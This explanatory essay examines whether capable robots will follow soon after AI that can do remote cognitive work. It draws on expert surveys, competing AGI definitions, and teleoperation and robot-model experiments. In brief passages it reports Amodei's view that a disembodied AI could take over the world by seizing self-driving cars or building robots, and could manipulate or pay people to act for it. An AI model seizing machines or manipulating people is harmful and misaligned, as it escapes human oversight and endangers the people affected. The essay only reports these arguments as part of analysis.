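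|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The 2023 figures predate most of the progress that led OpenAI to talk about an "AGI era", and researchers would probably give earlier dates today. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The monthly panel behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is a smaller and more recent source. The institute asked that panel about AI timelines in April and May 2026 and had covered robotics in a separate round.

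Slightly different definitions have produced surprisingly similar dates. In the 2019 survey presented in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machines only had to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This should be much easier than doing every task, especially if the last few percent include the most delicate physical work. But according to *Futures with Digital Minds*, the median date was 2060, almost the same as for "every task" in 2016 and 2022. The surveys had different respondents, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that researchers may respond more to the general idea of human-level AI than to the exact tasks it has to do.

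### Why are the two dates 69 years apart?

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Full automation of labor should therefore arrive by the time high-level machine intelligence does, or very soon after. Respondents instead predicted it would arrive about 70 years later. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the two questions went to different people, so individual respondents weren't contradicting themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views.

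Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They suggest that people may think of physical manipulation when they imagine automating an occupation, but not when they imagine automating a task. For example, people might picture a roofer when asked about occupations, but writing a report when asked about tasks. If so, the 69-year gap would partly reflect how far researchers expected robots to lag behind cognition, even though both definitions include physical work. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues left this suggestion out of the version they published in a journal in October 2025.

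Other answers in the survey make it unlikely that physical work explains most of the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, participants named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical work received the most answers (91), followed by the sciences (77), health care (56), management (49), and arts, media and sport (39). Some health care jobs need skilled hands, but construction and repair work, the obvious choices for someone who expected robotics to lag, were not in the top five.

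The same split between tasks and occupations appears in work that needs no robot. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper, without human help, by about 2042. But they expected the occupation of AI researcher to become fully automatable only after 2050, and later than that of surgeon. AI researchers do more than write papers, but hardly any of the rest requires a body. Respondents seem to have found it harder to imagine automating a whole job than a task, whether or not the job was physical. (They may also have known their own job too well to think a machine could do it.)

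Another possible explanation is that some respondents ignored the instruction about adoption. Laws, unions and customers can keep people in jobs for decades after machines are able to do them. The 2026 review mistakenly describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Researchers who spent about 16 minutes on the entire survey could easily have made the same mistake.

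The order of the questions might also have mattered. Participants considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before the question about full automation, and thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of complications. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The method of combining answers can exaggerate a disagreement. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, and 2116 is the year when the average reaches 50%. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 45 are certain that full automation will arrive in 2040, 45 are certain that it will never happen, and the other ten give dates spread evenly between 2040 and 2200. The average curve jumps to 45% in 2040, then rises slowly to 50% in 2120. If just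 three people switched from "never" to 2040, the 50% date would fall to 2072. The actual curves are smoother, but a small minority can still move the date by decades when the average rises slowly.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and averaging both depend on judgment calls. The two forecasts are much closer together in their early parts, where respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037.

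The gap is therefore mostly evidence about how wording affects people's answers (framing). It had already appeared in the 2016 survey, for which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a forecast of 122 years until full automation. It would be a mistake to cite 2116 as the date when researchers expect robots to catch up, or 2047 as their date for AI that can do office work.

### Laundry, LEGO and electrical wiring

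Questions about specific tasks are less open to interpretation. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues drew up a list of 39 tasks and asked when AI would be able to do them. A task counted as feasible once a top laboratory with ample resources could build a system for it within a year, if it wanted to. About 250 people gave estimates for each task.

Four of the tasks clearly require a robot. Three are to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, to build any LEGO set from its instructions with non-specialized hardware, and to run five kilometers through city streets on two legs faster than the fastest humans. The fourth and hardest is to install the electrical wiring in a new home, given a one-sentence description and the information that a human electrician would get.

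The LEGO task resembles the Metaculus task of assembling a model Ferrari. It is broader, since the robot has to assemble *any* set, but the bricks fit together in standard ways. To show respondents the state of the art, the survey cited work from 2016 in which a robot joined single large LEGO pieces.

| Task | Kind | Year with a 50% chance, as forecast in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Physical | By 2033 |
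| Write a bestselling novel or story | Cognitive | By 2033 |
| Build any LEGO set | Physical | By 2033 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | Cognitive | By 2033 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | Physical | By 2033 |
| Wire a new home | Physical | 2040 |
| Research and write a machine learning paper | Cognitive | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | Cognitive | 2045 |
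| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Cognitive | 2050 |

Among the tasks respondents expected AI to do by 2033, folding laundry came before writing a bestseller, and building LEGO came just before the Putnam competition. They expected the robot runner slightly later. So they expected physical and intellectual tasks to be mastered in a mixed order, rather than all the intellectual ones first. They expected even the wiring two years before the research paper.

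The two-year gap between wiring and the research paper is too small to mean much. The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which it would have a given probability, but 34 years away when they asked for its probability by a given year. If wording can make that much difference, a two-year gap between tasks could easily be noise. Each person also answered questions about only four tasks, so we can't tell how many would have put wiring before the research paper.

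Respondents expected wiring seven years before high-level machine intelligence, but the definition rules out the reverse order, because such a machine must be able to do wiring. A comparison with the hardest purely cognitive tasks is more useful, and respondents didn't expect robots to take much longer than AI that could do those tasks.

### Did respondents expect robotics to follow?

The dates don't show that respondents believed robotics follows from cognition. If they had thought that AI would first become a competent researcher and then solve robotics, they should have put wiring shortly after research, not before it. Dates like these could come from expecting roboticists to make steady progress without help from general AI, or from expecting the same improvements in machine learning to help with both research and robotics.

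Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys is more informative, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between them. Those releases gave anyone who thought that robotics follows from cognitive progress a reason to expect robots sooner. For respondents who gave a year for each probability, Grace and colleagues calculated how much the 50% dates had moved, using an average that excludes extreme answers.

| Milestone | Years earlier in 2023 than in 2022 | Confidence interval |
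|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Build any LEGO set | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
| Automate truck drivers | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Automate surgeons | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Write a bestseller | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Automate AI researchers | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| High-level machine intelligence | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |

The forecast for AI researchers moved more than 20 years earlier, while those for laundry, LEGO and truck driving barely changed. Most respondents apparently didn't see a better chatbot as a reason to expect better robots, although the forecasts for surgeons and the robot runner did move. Laundry and LEGO had less room to move because people already expected them within about ten years, but the same was true of bestsellers, and that forecast moved by six years.

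Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople to be automated later than respondents had in 2016. They expected only the fourth occupation, AI researcher, to be automated earlier, and it is the only one of the four that a person can do entirely at a computer.

High-level machine intelligence includes every physical task, yet its date moved 12.5 years earlier while the dates for several physical milestones did not change. The more likely explanation is that many respondents were thinking mainly about cognitive work when they read "every task". They may instead have believed that the hardest physical tasks had become much closer while easy ones were unaffected, but this would be a strange thing to conclude from ChatGPT. A focus on cognitive work would support the suggestion about physical manipulation that Grace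 and colleagues dropped from the journal version, although it probably explains only a small part of the 69 years.

Events have not followed the order that respondents expected. They gave AI an even chance of solving a problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2050, ten years later than their forecast for wiring a house. In November 2026, 24 years ahead of that forecast, a proof made with AI settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof may not strictly count, because the survey's milestone allows no further human input. AI has made no comparable advance in household wiring.

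## The remote worker definitions and the argument that robots will follow

Several recent definitions of AGI are modeled on an employee who works from home. This employee reads, writes, joins video calls and uses software, but handles nothing except a keyboard and mouse, so an AI could meet these definitions without being able to wire a house. Some of the people who proposed them nevertheless expect capable robots to follow soon after such an AI, and they and their allies have given the most detailed reasons for thinking that robotics follows from cognition.

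### Four definitions modeled on a person at a computer

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. The essay *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* describes a "drop-in remote worker" that a company would onboard like a new employee. It would message its colleagues, use the company's software and spend weeks completing a large project on its own. Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by 2027, meaning systems that could automate basically all cognitive jobs, or "all jobs that could be done remotely". He complained that other people defined AGI too loosely by applying the term to a really good chatbot.

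Aschenbrenner allows in the same essay that robotics might take longer. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he says he used to think slow progress in robotics would limit AI's effects on the world. He now considers robotics mainly a problem of machine learning algorithms rather than hardware, and expects automated AI researchers to solve it. He therefore asserts that robots will follow, with a delay of a few years at most. During that time, the remaining algorithmic problems would be solved, robots would be tested in the physical world, and the first robots would be built before robots can build their own factories.

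Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes about "powerful AI" instead of AGI. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, repeats a definition he first gave in 2024. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and has every interface available to a person working virtually. It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer and could in theory design robots for itself.

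Amodei also writes that powerful AI does everything its interfaces allow, including "remote operations", more skillfully than the most capable humans. Operating a robot from a desk is a remote operation, so on a literal reading powerful AI would be the best robot operator in the world as soon as it existed. He probably didn't mean to claim this, since he lists robots separately and doesn't say how well the system would control them. Later in the essay he answers the objection that an AI without a body couldn't take over the world by saying that it could seize existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. He doesn't estimate how long the robots would take.

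METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines AGI more modestly. In its briefing *AGI*, the term means AI that can do "the vast majority of non-physical work" as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. METR mentions general-purpose robots only as something AGI could lead to, especially if AI automates research in AI and robotics, and takes no position on whether they will come soon.

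In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs several days of work for either an AI or a skilled professional. The subject gets a computer with internet access and software such as Zoom, and Ng doesn't mention robots. The judge might train the subject as a call center operator and then have it take calls while receiving feedback. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The judge doesn't reveal the task in advance, so developers can't prepare an AI for that particular task.

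Ng's rules don't stop a judge from connecting the computer to a robot and spending the first day teaching the subject to operate it. Any definition that refers to remote work has a similar problem, because some physical work can be done remotely. Someone who drives an excavator from an office 500 kilometers away is working remotely, even though the job is to move earth. Aschenbrenner's "all jobs that could be done remotely" seems to cover this person, while METR's "non-physical work" may not. Few people have such jobs now, so an AI could fail at all of them and still do nearly all remote work. But if the definition covers every job that a person *could* do remotely with a suitable robot, a large part of physical work counts as remote.

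### Why a remote worker might be able to control a robot

*The AI industrial explosion part 5*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses this overlap to argue that AGI could control robots directly. The post defines AGI as a system that can automate essentially all remote tasks. It points out that people already drive cars, direct air traffic and perform surgery from a distance. An AI that can do all remote work should be able to do the same, given three premises:

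- People can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine passably within a few hours and proficiently within months.
- Existing robots are good enough to do useful work when a skilled person controls them.
- An AI that can do all remote work has the abilities this person relies on, including real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job.

There is good evidence that existing robots can do useful work. Researchers often train robots by recording people controlling them through a task many times, then training a model to imitate the recordings. These recordings also show what a robot's body can do, regardless of the quality of its software. According to the LessWrong post, they show quite simple grippers doing a broad range of household and tabletop tasks, though few of the tasks involve using tools or applying much force.

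If direct control works, physical skill could also spread very quickly. Phillip Isola, an AI researcher at MIT, explains in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that robots mostly run their own software, which engineers adapt to each type of machine. A general model running in a data center could instead control any robot with an internet connection. The robots would need no new parts, though perhaps a software update to give the model access to their sensors and motors. But Isola says that dedicated software still performs far better, and that slow models and slow connections leave long gaps between commands.

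The delays may not matter for stacking boxes, but they do for catching a plate. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* suggests that AGI might run many times faster than a human, or that a slow model could make the decisions while a small, fast one controls the movements. But if someone has to train a separate controller for each robot, the general system isn't doing the skilled part, and the robot can't do that part until its controller works.

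The premise about the AI's abilities is the hardest to defend. Accountants and translators do very little real-time control, and writing a contract doesn't require predicting how a cable will bend, so an AI could do most remote jobs without these abilities. It might also have learned those jobs from enormous numbers of examples, and need just as many to learn to use a robot. The post replies that doing *all* remote work is hard and includes learning on the job. It adds that a system that could do paperwork but not operate machines is logically possible, but that AI probably won't develop that way.

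Steven Byrnes, who researches AGI safety, avoids the problem by including the use of robots in his definition. In *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), he describes AGI as something that can found companies, do research, learn new skills and use "arbitrary teleoperated robots after very little practice", and adds that it doesn't exist yet. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he was still discussing "brain-like AGI" as a qualitatively different next generation of AI.

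This definition makes the link to robotics certain, because a system that needed a million demonstrations to use a new robot arm would not count as AGI. But we can't use it to predict how soon robots will arrive after AI that does office work. If Amodei's powerful AI arrived in 2027 and was very bad at controlling robots, Byrnes could say that AGI had not arrived. Byrnes and Aschenbrenner can both say that robots follow soon after AGI and still disagree by decades about when robots will be able to cook dinner.

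### Learning from less data

Someone who doubts that a general system could control robots immediately might still expect it to learn to do so quickly. Aschenbrenner points out that language models had an easy start because the internet gave them a huge amount of text to learn from. No similar collection of robot movements exists.

Companies are trying to build datasets for training robots. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* reports that some pay people to operate robots in laboratories, factories and homes. Others pay people to do everyday tasks while wearing gloves or exoskeletons that record their movements. Robots good enough to do useful work would produce more data as they worked, which would improve them further. But Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild, describes a "chicken-and-egg problem", since a company needs good robots to collect this data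 and needs the data to make good robots.

Algorithms that learned more from each hour of data could solve this problem. A company might then need only thousands of hours of recordings instead of hundreds of millions, and could afford to pay people to control the robots while recording. Aschenbrenner suggests starting from a model already trained on text and images, then using artificial data, simulation and reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error.

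People who are optimistic about such algorithms often mention that a teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. This shows that fast learning is possible, but the teenager has already spent 16 years looking at things and moving around. Evolution may have contributed even more, which is one common explanation of Moravec's paradox. An AI that has mostly read text doesn't have this head start. Videos might provide part of it, since they show how objects fall, roll and break.

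Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, has a well-known objection based on the fact that videos don't show how things feel. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that these robots will not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions, or perhaps billions, of dollars that investors are spending to train them. He notes that researchers have been trying to get robot hands to manipulate objects for more than 65 years.

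Brooks thinks human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. The skin of the hand has about 17,000 mechanoreceptors, cells that respond to pressure, stretching and vibration. Current training methods don't try to reproduce what these cells sense. Clara Collier, who moderated a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), understands Brooks to mean that engineers may not have the sensors to record such data. If so, better algorithms would be little help, because even an algorithm that needs only a thousandth as much touch data can't learn from data that nobody has collected.

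*The AI industrial explosion part 5* replies that people can do a great deal without touch. People grip too hard and fumble quick movements when researchers numb their fingertips, but they can still pick up a brimming glass without spilling it. Some people whose hands are permanently numb learn to guide them by sight. Other people farm, weld and do construction work with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable. Collier also mentions the possible reply that robots could combine pressure sensors with other kinds, such as infrared, much as self-driving cars use radar and lidar to make up for cameras that see less well than human eyes.

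These are good examples of how little touch many jobs require, but they are weaker evidence about how much touch people need to learn them. Most people with numb hands learned to handle things when they could still feel them, and someone using a split hook feels the cable pull against the shoulder. The post also says that human intelligence makes up for the missing sensations, and that AGI will do the same. That only works if the AI adapts as well as a person, so the reply to Brooks depends on the same ability that was in doubt for direct control.

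Brooks and the LessWrong post also discuss different goals. Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots in 15 years, but thinks they will look like neither today's robots nor humans. The post concedes that no robot hand matches a human one, but calls the point "largely academic" because its question is whether AGI could automate heavy industry. In a factory, engineers can bolt a welding torch to a robot arm, so the arm doesn't need fingers to hold it.

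The post estimates how much dexterity an economy that mostly built robots, chips and power plants would need. It uses the O\*NET database to break the occupations involved into tasks, and weights each task by the number of people who do it. More than half of the tasks are either unnecessary in such an economy or suitable for a remote worker. Another 6% consist of operating machines such as cranes, and 8% consist of inspecting or measuring things.

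The remaining 33% of tasks require movement and manual dexterity. Factory jobs account for half of this manual work, outdoor jobs for 32%, and maintenance and repair for 18%. Maintenance and repair is therefore only about 6% of all tasks, but the post describes it as particularly difficult because breakdowns are unpredictable and the faulty part is often in a cramped space.

These estimates suggest that robots could transform industry without having hands like a human's. They don't show that robots would soon have human-level physical skill, which is the assumption at issue. Many people who make this assumption might be satisfied with the weaker conclusion, even though it allows for robots that can run a steel mill but can't dress a toddler.

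### Research at the speed of physical trials

Aschenbrenner and Amodei can accept most of these objections, because they expect the first AGI to do the research that makes robots good, and it doesn't need to be good with robots itself to do that. Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of automated researchers, and Amodei imagines millions of copies of his powerful AI, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. If researchers can solve the remaining problems in robotics at all, this many should solve them quickly. They could train robots in simulation, and a company that owned such a system would have little trouble paying for the work.

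This argument also assumes that a lack of research is holding robotics back. Cotra agrees, and suspects that the "brains" of humanoid robots, more than their bodies, keep them from being useful yet. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. Lee is more worried about the bodies. He doubts that today's hardware comes close to human hands, and says that matching some things the body does, such as healing a cut finger, might even take a different kind of technology.

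Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that robotics research needs expensive feedback from the real world. An AI can test whether it has built a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but testing whether an algorithm makes a robot better at folding shirts eventually requires a real robot and real shirts. The article grants that better simulations would help, but argues that current robots could not do every task that humans can, even with the best possible algorithm.

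A simple formula shows how much the need for physical trials could slow research. Suppose robotics needs *T* years of research at the human pace, and that researchers spend a share *f* of this time waiting for physical trials. AI speeds up the rest by a factor of *k* but can't speed up the trials. The research then takes

*T* × [*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*] years.

If *T* is ten years, the results are:

| Share of time spent on physical trials | Years of research if AI thinks 10 times faster | If AI thinks 100 times faster |
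|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.1 |

If physical trials take up a third of the time humans would need for the research, an AI that thinks 100 times faster than humans would not finish much sooner than one that thinks 10 times faster. Aschenbrenner's delay of a few years is reasonable if the missing research would take humans a decade and trials account for about 30% of that time. But if it would take humans 40 years, the same share would cause a delay of more than 12 years, however fast the AI could think.

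AI could also reduce the time spent on trials by testing a thousand robots at once or by replacing physical trials with simulated ones. Testing robots in parallel doesn't help when one experiment depends on the result of another. If simulation replaced two-thirds of the trials in the 30% case, the research would take about as long as in the 10% case.

A good simulator requires real measurements of how things slip, bend and tear. A comment on *The AI industrial explosion part 5* says that simulators are still too unlike the real world to train robots for many manipulation tasks. It adds that improving them mostly takes skill in programming and physics, and that AI could help a lot with this well before AGI. The prospect of such help is one of the better reasons to expect robots sooner, because it doesn't require a system that can do everything.

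Lee thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype robot as capable as a person to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. The prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Brooks has seen the same delay with self-driving cars, and writes that getting a technology to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than getting it to work at first.

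Cotra suggests extrapolating from the growth in production once there is a clear trend, and gives the example of production that doubles every year. At that rate, companies starting at 10,000 humanoid robots a year, which she estimates is about the current rate, would need a little over 13 years to build 100 million in total. This falls within Lee's range, though Cotra is much more optimistic than Lee. To build that many in five years, companies would have to increase production about tenfold every year. The LessWrong post cites an earlier part of its series as showing that manufacturing robots at scale would take only a few years once engineers knew what to build, so it assumes growth much closer to tenfold a year.

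A single robot could demonstrate human-level physical skill, so the number of robots matters a lot for the economy but not for whether robotics follows from cognition. Aschenbrenner's timetable of a few years includes building the first robots, so his claim is stronger than the assumption requires. A critic could reject his timetable for factories and still agree with him about when the first capable robot will exist.

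Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could sustain and expand itself without any human workers, including in mines, power plants and chip factories. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. Yet by Cotra's account, Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary *cognitive* abilities within ten years, so most of their disagreement is about robots and the physical world.

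### Using human hands in the meantime

Even if robots come late, AI could direct people to do physical work. Aschenbrenner expects factories to go through a stage where AI makes the decisions and humans do the physical labor, before robots take over that labor completely. Amodei mentions in a footnote that powerful AI could manipulate or pay large numbers of people to act for it. Cotra describes unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do.

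Anyone who argues that AI could act through human workers accepts that robots will come later, because the workers would be unnecessary if robots could already do the job. The argument concerns what AI could achieve in the physical world, not how soon it would have physical skill of its own. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this delay. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through willing humans a decade or more before robots could cost-effectively do everything people can.

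An AI could make unskilled workers more useful. Someone who has never repaired a pump could do it if an expert watched through a camera and pointed out each bolt. This works much less well when the movement itself is difficult. A novice welder can be told through an earpiece to keep the torch at a steady angle, but their hand will still shake.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI would need. Cotra asks whether a few thousand could be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee thinks it would take far more, possibly tens of millions, because the jobs robots can't do are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, somebody has to be there. He also hopes people wouldn't put up with being told what to do all day, though they might if the pay were good enough.

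### Performing tasks or learning them

Much of the argument depends on whether "general" means that a system performs a very large number of existing tasks or that it learns new tasks as quickly as a person does. Someone who reads about an AI that can do every remote job may not notice which of these the author means.

Suppose two companies each build an AI that can do every remote job that exists today. Company A recorded thousands of people in every occupation and trained its model until it matched them. Company B's model started with less knowledge but learned each job in a few weeks, as a new employee would. At launch, customers might be unable to tell the two products apart, and both would satisfy a definition that requires only that an AI can do remote work.

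When a customer asks the two companies to use an unfamiliar robot, B's model becomes passable after a few hours of practice and some mistakes. A's model first needs a large collection of robot recordings, which are scarce, so although Company A has met the definition of AGI, it is not much closer to a household robot.

The definitions vary in how much learning they require.

| Definition | What the AI has to do | Whether it has to learn new work like a person |
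|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Nearly all jobs that people could do remotely | Implied, since a company onboards it like a new employee |
| Amodei | Anything a person can do virtually, but better | Not stated |
| METR | The vast majority of non-physical work, at an expert level | Not stated |
| Ng | Any work that a judge sets through a computer | Yes, with training and feedback over several days |
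| Byrnes | What ambitious adults can do, including using robots remotely | Yes, after very little practice |

Ng's test may therefore be a better guide to whether robots will follow than Amodei's definition, even though only Amodei's mentions robots. A system that could take any job a judge invented and learn it within a few days would probably also be good at learning to control robots. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also connected AGI with learning, saying at the launch of GPT-5 that we would have AGI when AI systems could learn continuously.

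However, not all fast learning would help a robot. Aschenbrenner describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received a textbook and a dictionary for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person could from the same materials. It learned this from books, but no book can teach exactly how hard to turn a screw before the thread strips, so a robot has to learn that by practicing.

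Burnell and colleagues noted that people's ability to learn facts can be separate from their ability to learn skills. An AI might likewise learn a new company's tax rules in a minute but need months of practice to tie a knot. Learning from practice, with feedback from cameras and other sensors, is what makes capable robots likely to follow, and a few days in a call center would test only part of that ability.

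An AI that learns slowly could partly compensate by practicing on many robots at once. Suppose a person needs 100 hours to become good at a task with a particular robot, and an AI needs 1,000 times as much practice. A company could run 1,000 robots for 100 hours each and then copy the skill to every other robot it owned. If each hour of practice cost $20, the company would pay $2 million, which is cheap for a common task such as packing boxes. Five thousand such tasks would cost $10 billion, which is within reach of the largest AI companies.

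This approach works best for tasks that recur often. A plumber may find a pipe that somebody installed wrongly decades ago, and a robot in the same position can't practice for 100,000 hours before fixing the leak. Maintenance work is full of such surprises. Robots that learn slowly might therefore take over much of factory work while people continued to do most repairs. Whether this counts as robotics "following" depends on what share of physical work one expects robots to do.

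Lee raises a similar issue about factory know-how. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the chip plants, because much of what the workers know about particular machines isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, or that the systems will learn well enough to work it out by trial and error. The first reply resembles Company A's method and the second resembles Company B's. Only B's method would help with machines that nobody had thought to collect data on.

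Company A's model could still produce capable robots indirectly. Part of robotics research can be done remotely, and the model could do that part as well as the human researchers it learned from. It might eventually invent an algorithm that learns as fast as people do. But the research would also need physical trials, which would limit its progress and delay capable robots by years at best. If AGI itself learns from practice as fast as a person, the delay could be as short as the practice time, at least for tasks that existing robots are physically able to do.

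A company that announces AGI could test fairly inexpensively which kind of system it has built. It could give the system a robot arm it has never used and a task it has never done, then count the hours of practice the system needs to match a person using the same arm for the first time.

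## What robots show about the link between cognition and physical skill

One test of the link between cognition and physical skill would be to give a robot arm to a system that everyone accepts as AGI and count the hours it needs to learn a new task. Nobody can do this yet, but researchers have run partial versions of the test on existing systems. They have had people and software each control the same robot, replaced the general model in a robot's software with a stronger or weaker one, and let language models operate a robot dog, a drone and a simulated humanoid.

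### The same robot with a person at the controls

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, can show whether the robot's hardware or its software limits its performance. If the person succeeds much more often than the software does with the same robot, the software is the bottleneck. If the person is also slow and clumsy at a task they do easily with their own hands, the likely causes are the robot's stiff fingers, its missing sense of touch or a poor interface.

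People work much more slowly through a robot than with their own hands. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had operators do ten everyday tasks, such as folding a towel and scooping rice, 40 times each with their bare hands and 40 times with each of several teleoperation systems. The operators succeeded in 397 of 400 attempts by hand. With the most reliable existing system, which lets the operator feel some of the forces on the robot's arms, they succeeded in 360 but took between four and ten times as long. Folding the towel took 22 seconds by hand and 198 seconds through the robot.

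A 90% success rate shows that the robot's grippers and hands were adequate for these tasks. The slowness is harder to explain. The lack of touch may account for some of it, since operators failed more often with the two systems that gave them no force feedback. But those systems differed in other ways too.

Zhou and colleagues also trained software on recordings of successful and failed attempts, and used it to make the operator's controls resist movements that were likely to fail. This prevented most of the failures, raising the total to 394 successes out of 400, but did little to reduce the delay. The tasks still took about four to nine times as long as by hand.

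A robot hand may be capable of tasks that its human operators almost always fail. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven tasks that involve turning an object within one hand, including using a screwdriver and replacing a light bulb. Operators using three existing teleoperation methods succeeded in 0% to 6% of attempts. Li and colleagues then used simulation to train a controller that works out how the fingers should push and slide, while the operator only indicates where the fingertips and the object should end up. With this controller and the same hand, operators succeeded in 75% of attempts.

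The controller received no touch-sensor readings, which counts against a strong form of Brooks's view that dexterity depends on touch. However, it got the object's exact position from a motion-capture system, which a robot in a home kitchen wouldn't have, and it needed separate training for each object.

A participant in the 2024 forum discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software* anticipated this kind of result. They argued that perfect software could do all sorts of tasks with relatively cheap hardware, and that robots need better sensors and custom grippers partly to make up for poor control.

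On a simple task, software can control a robot almost as well as a person can. In *Teleopit* (2026), human operators got a humanoid robot to put a bottle into a box in 96 of 100 attempts. Two models trained on recordings of the successful attempts then controlled the robot without an operator in the same setting. One succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts and the other in 19 of 20.

| Tasks | Bare hands | Person controlling the robot | Robot alone |
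|---|---|---|---|
| Ten everyday tasks (Zhou and colleagues) | 99% | 77–90%, or 98.5% with assistance | – |
| Putting a bottle into a box (*Teleopit*) | – | 96% | 90–95% |
| Turning and using objects within one hand (Li and colleagues) | – | 0–6%, or 75% with the learned controller | 40–73% on shortened versions of three tasks |

People and software can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In the user study in *SAPS* (2026), 13 people shared control of a real robot with a pretrained robot model. Together, they succeeded significantly more often than either the model or the person alone, so neither alone had reached the limit of the hardware.

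The argument that AGI could control robots directly rests partly on the premise that existing robots can do useful work under good control. These experiments support that premise, but they don't show that a general system would provide that control. The robots that worked alone had learned each task from dozens of demonstrations, and they did the tasks on a table rather than in a place like the space under a sink.

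Demonstrations are also expensive to collect (Stanford Emerging Technology Review, 2026), but recording human hands may reduce the cost. In *TouchBridge* (2026), recording human hands was seven times as fast as teleoperating a robot. Models trained on these recordings succeeded nearly as often as models trained on the same number of teleoperated demonstrations (72.5% against 77.5%).

### What a general model contributes to a robot foundation model

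Developers usually build a robot foundation model around a general one, in three steps:

1. They start with a vision-language model, which has learned from a huge collection of images and text to answer questions about pictures. Its vision encoder turns each image into numbers that the language part can process along with words.
2. They add a way to output movements. For RT-2, in 2023, Google DeepMind represented movements as tokens, the units in which a language model produces text. Many later models have a separate network for movement. *ABot-M0* (2026), for example, pairs a vision-language model of about four billion parameters with a 16-layer movement network.
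3. They train the combined model on recordings of robots doing tasks, so that it imitates the recorded movements.

If robotics follows from cognition, a better model in step 1 should produce a better robot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested this by keeping the other two steps simple and almost identical while they swapped the general model. Their robot model computes

movement = *h*(*V*(image, instruction, *q*)).

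Here *V* is the vision-language model and *q* is an extra input that learns to collect whatever information the movement depends on. The small network *h*, which turns the result into a movement, is almost the only part they added. For each recorded example, training reduces the error

‖*p* − *p*′‖² + *c*,

where *p* is the predicted change in the gripper's position, *p*′ is the recorded change, and *c* is a penalty for wrongly opening or closing the gripper. Understanding the instruction therefore helps the model only if it leads to a better movement.

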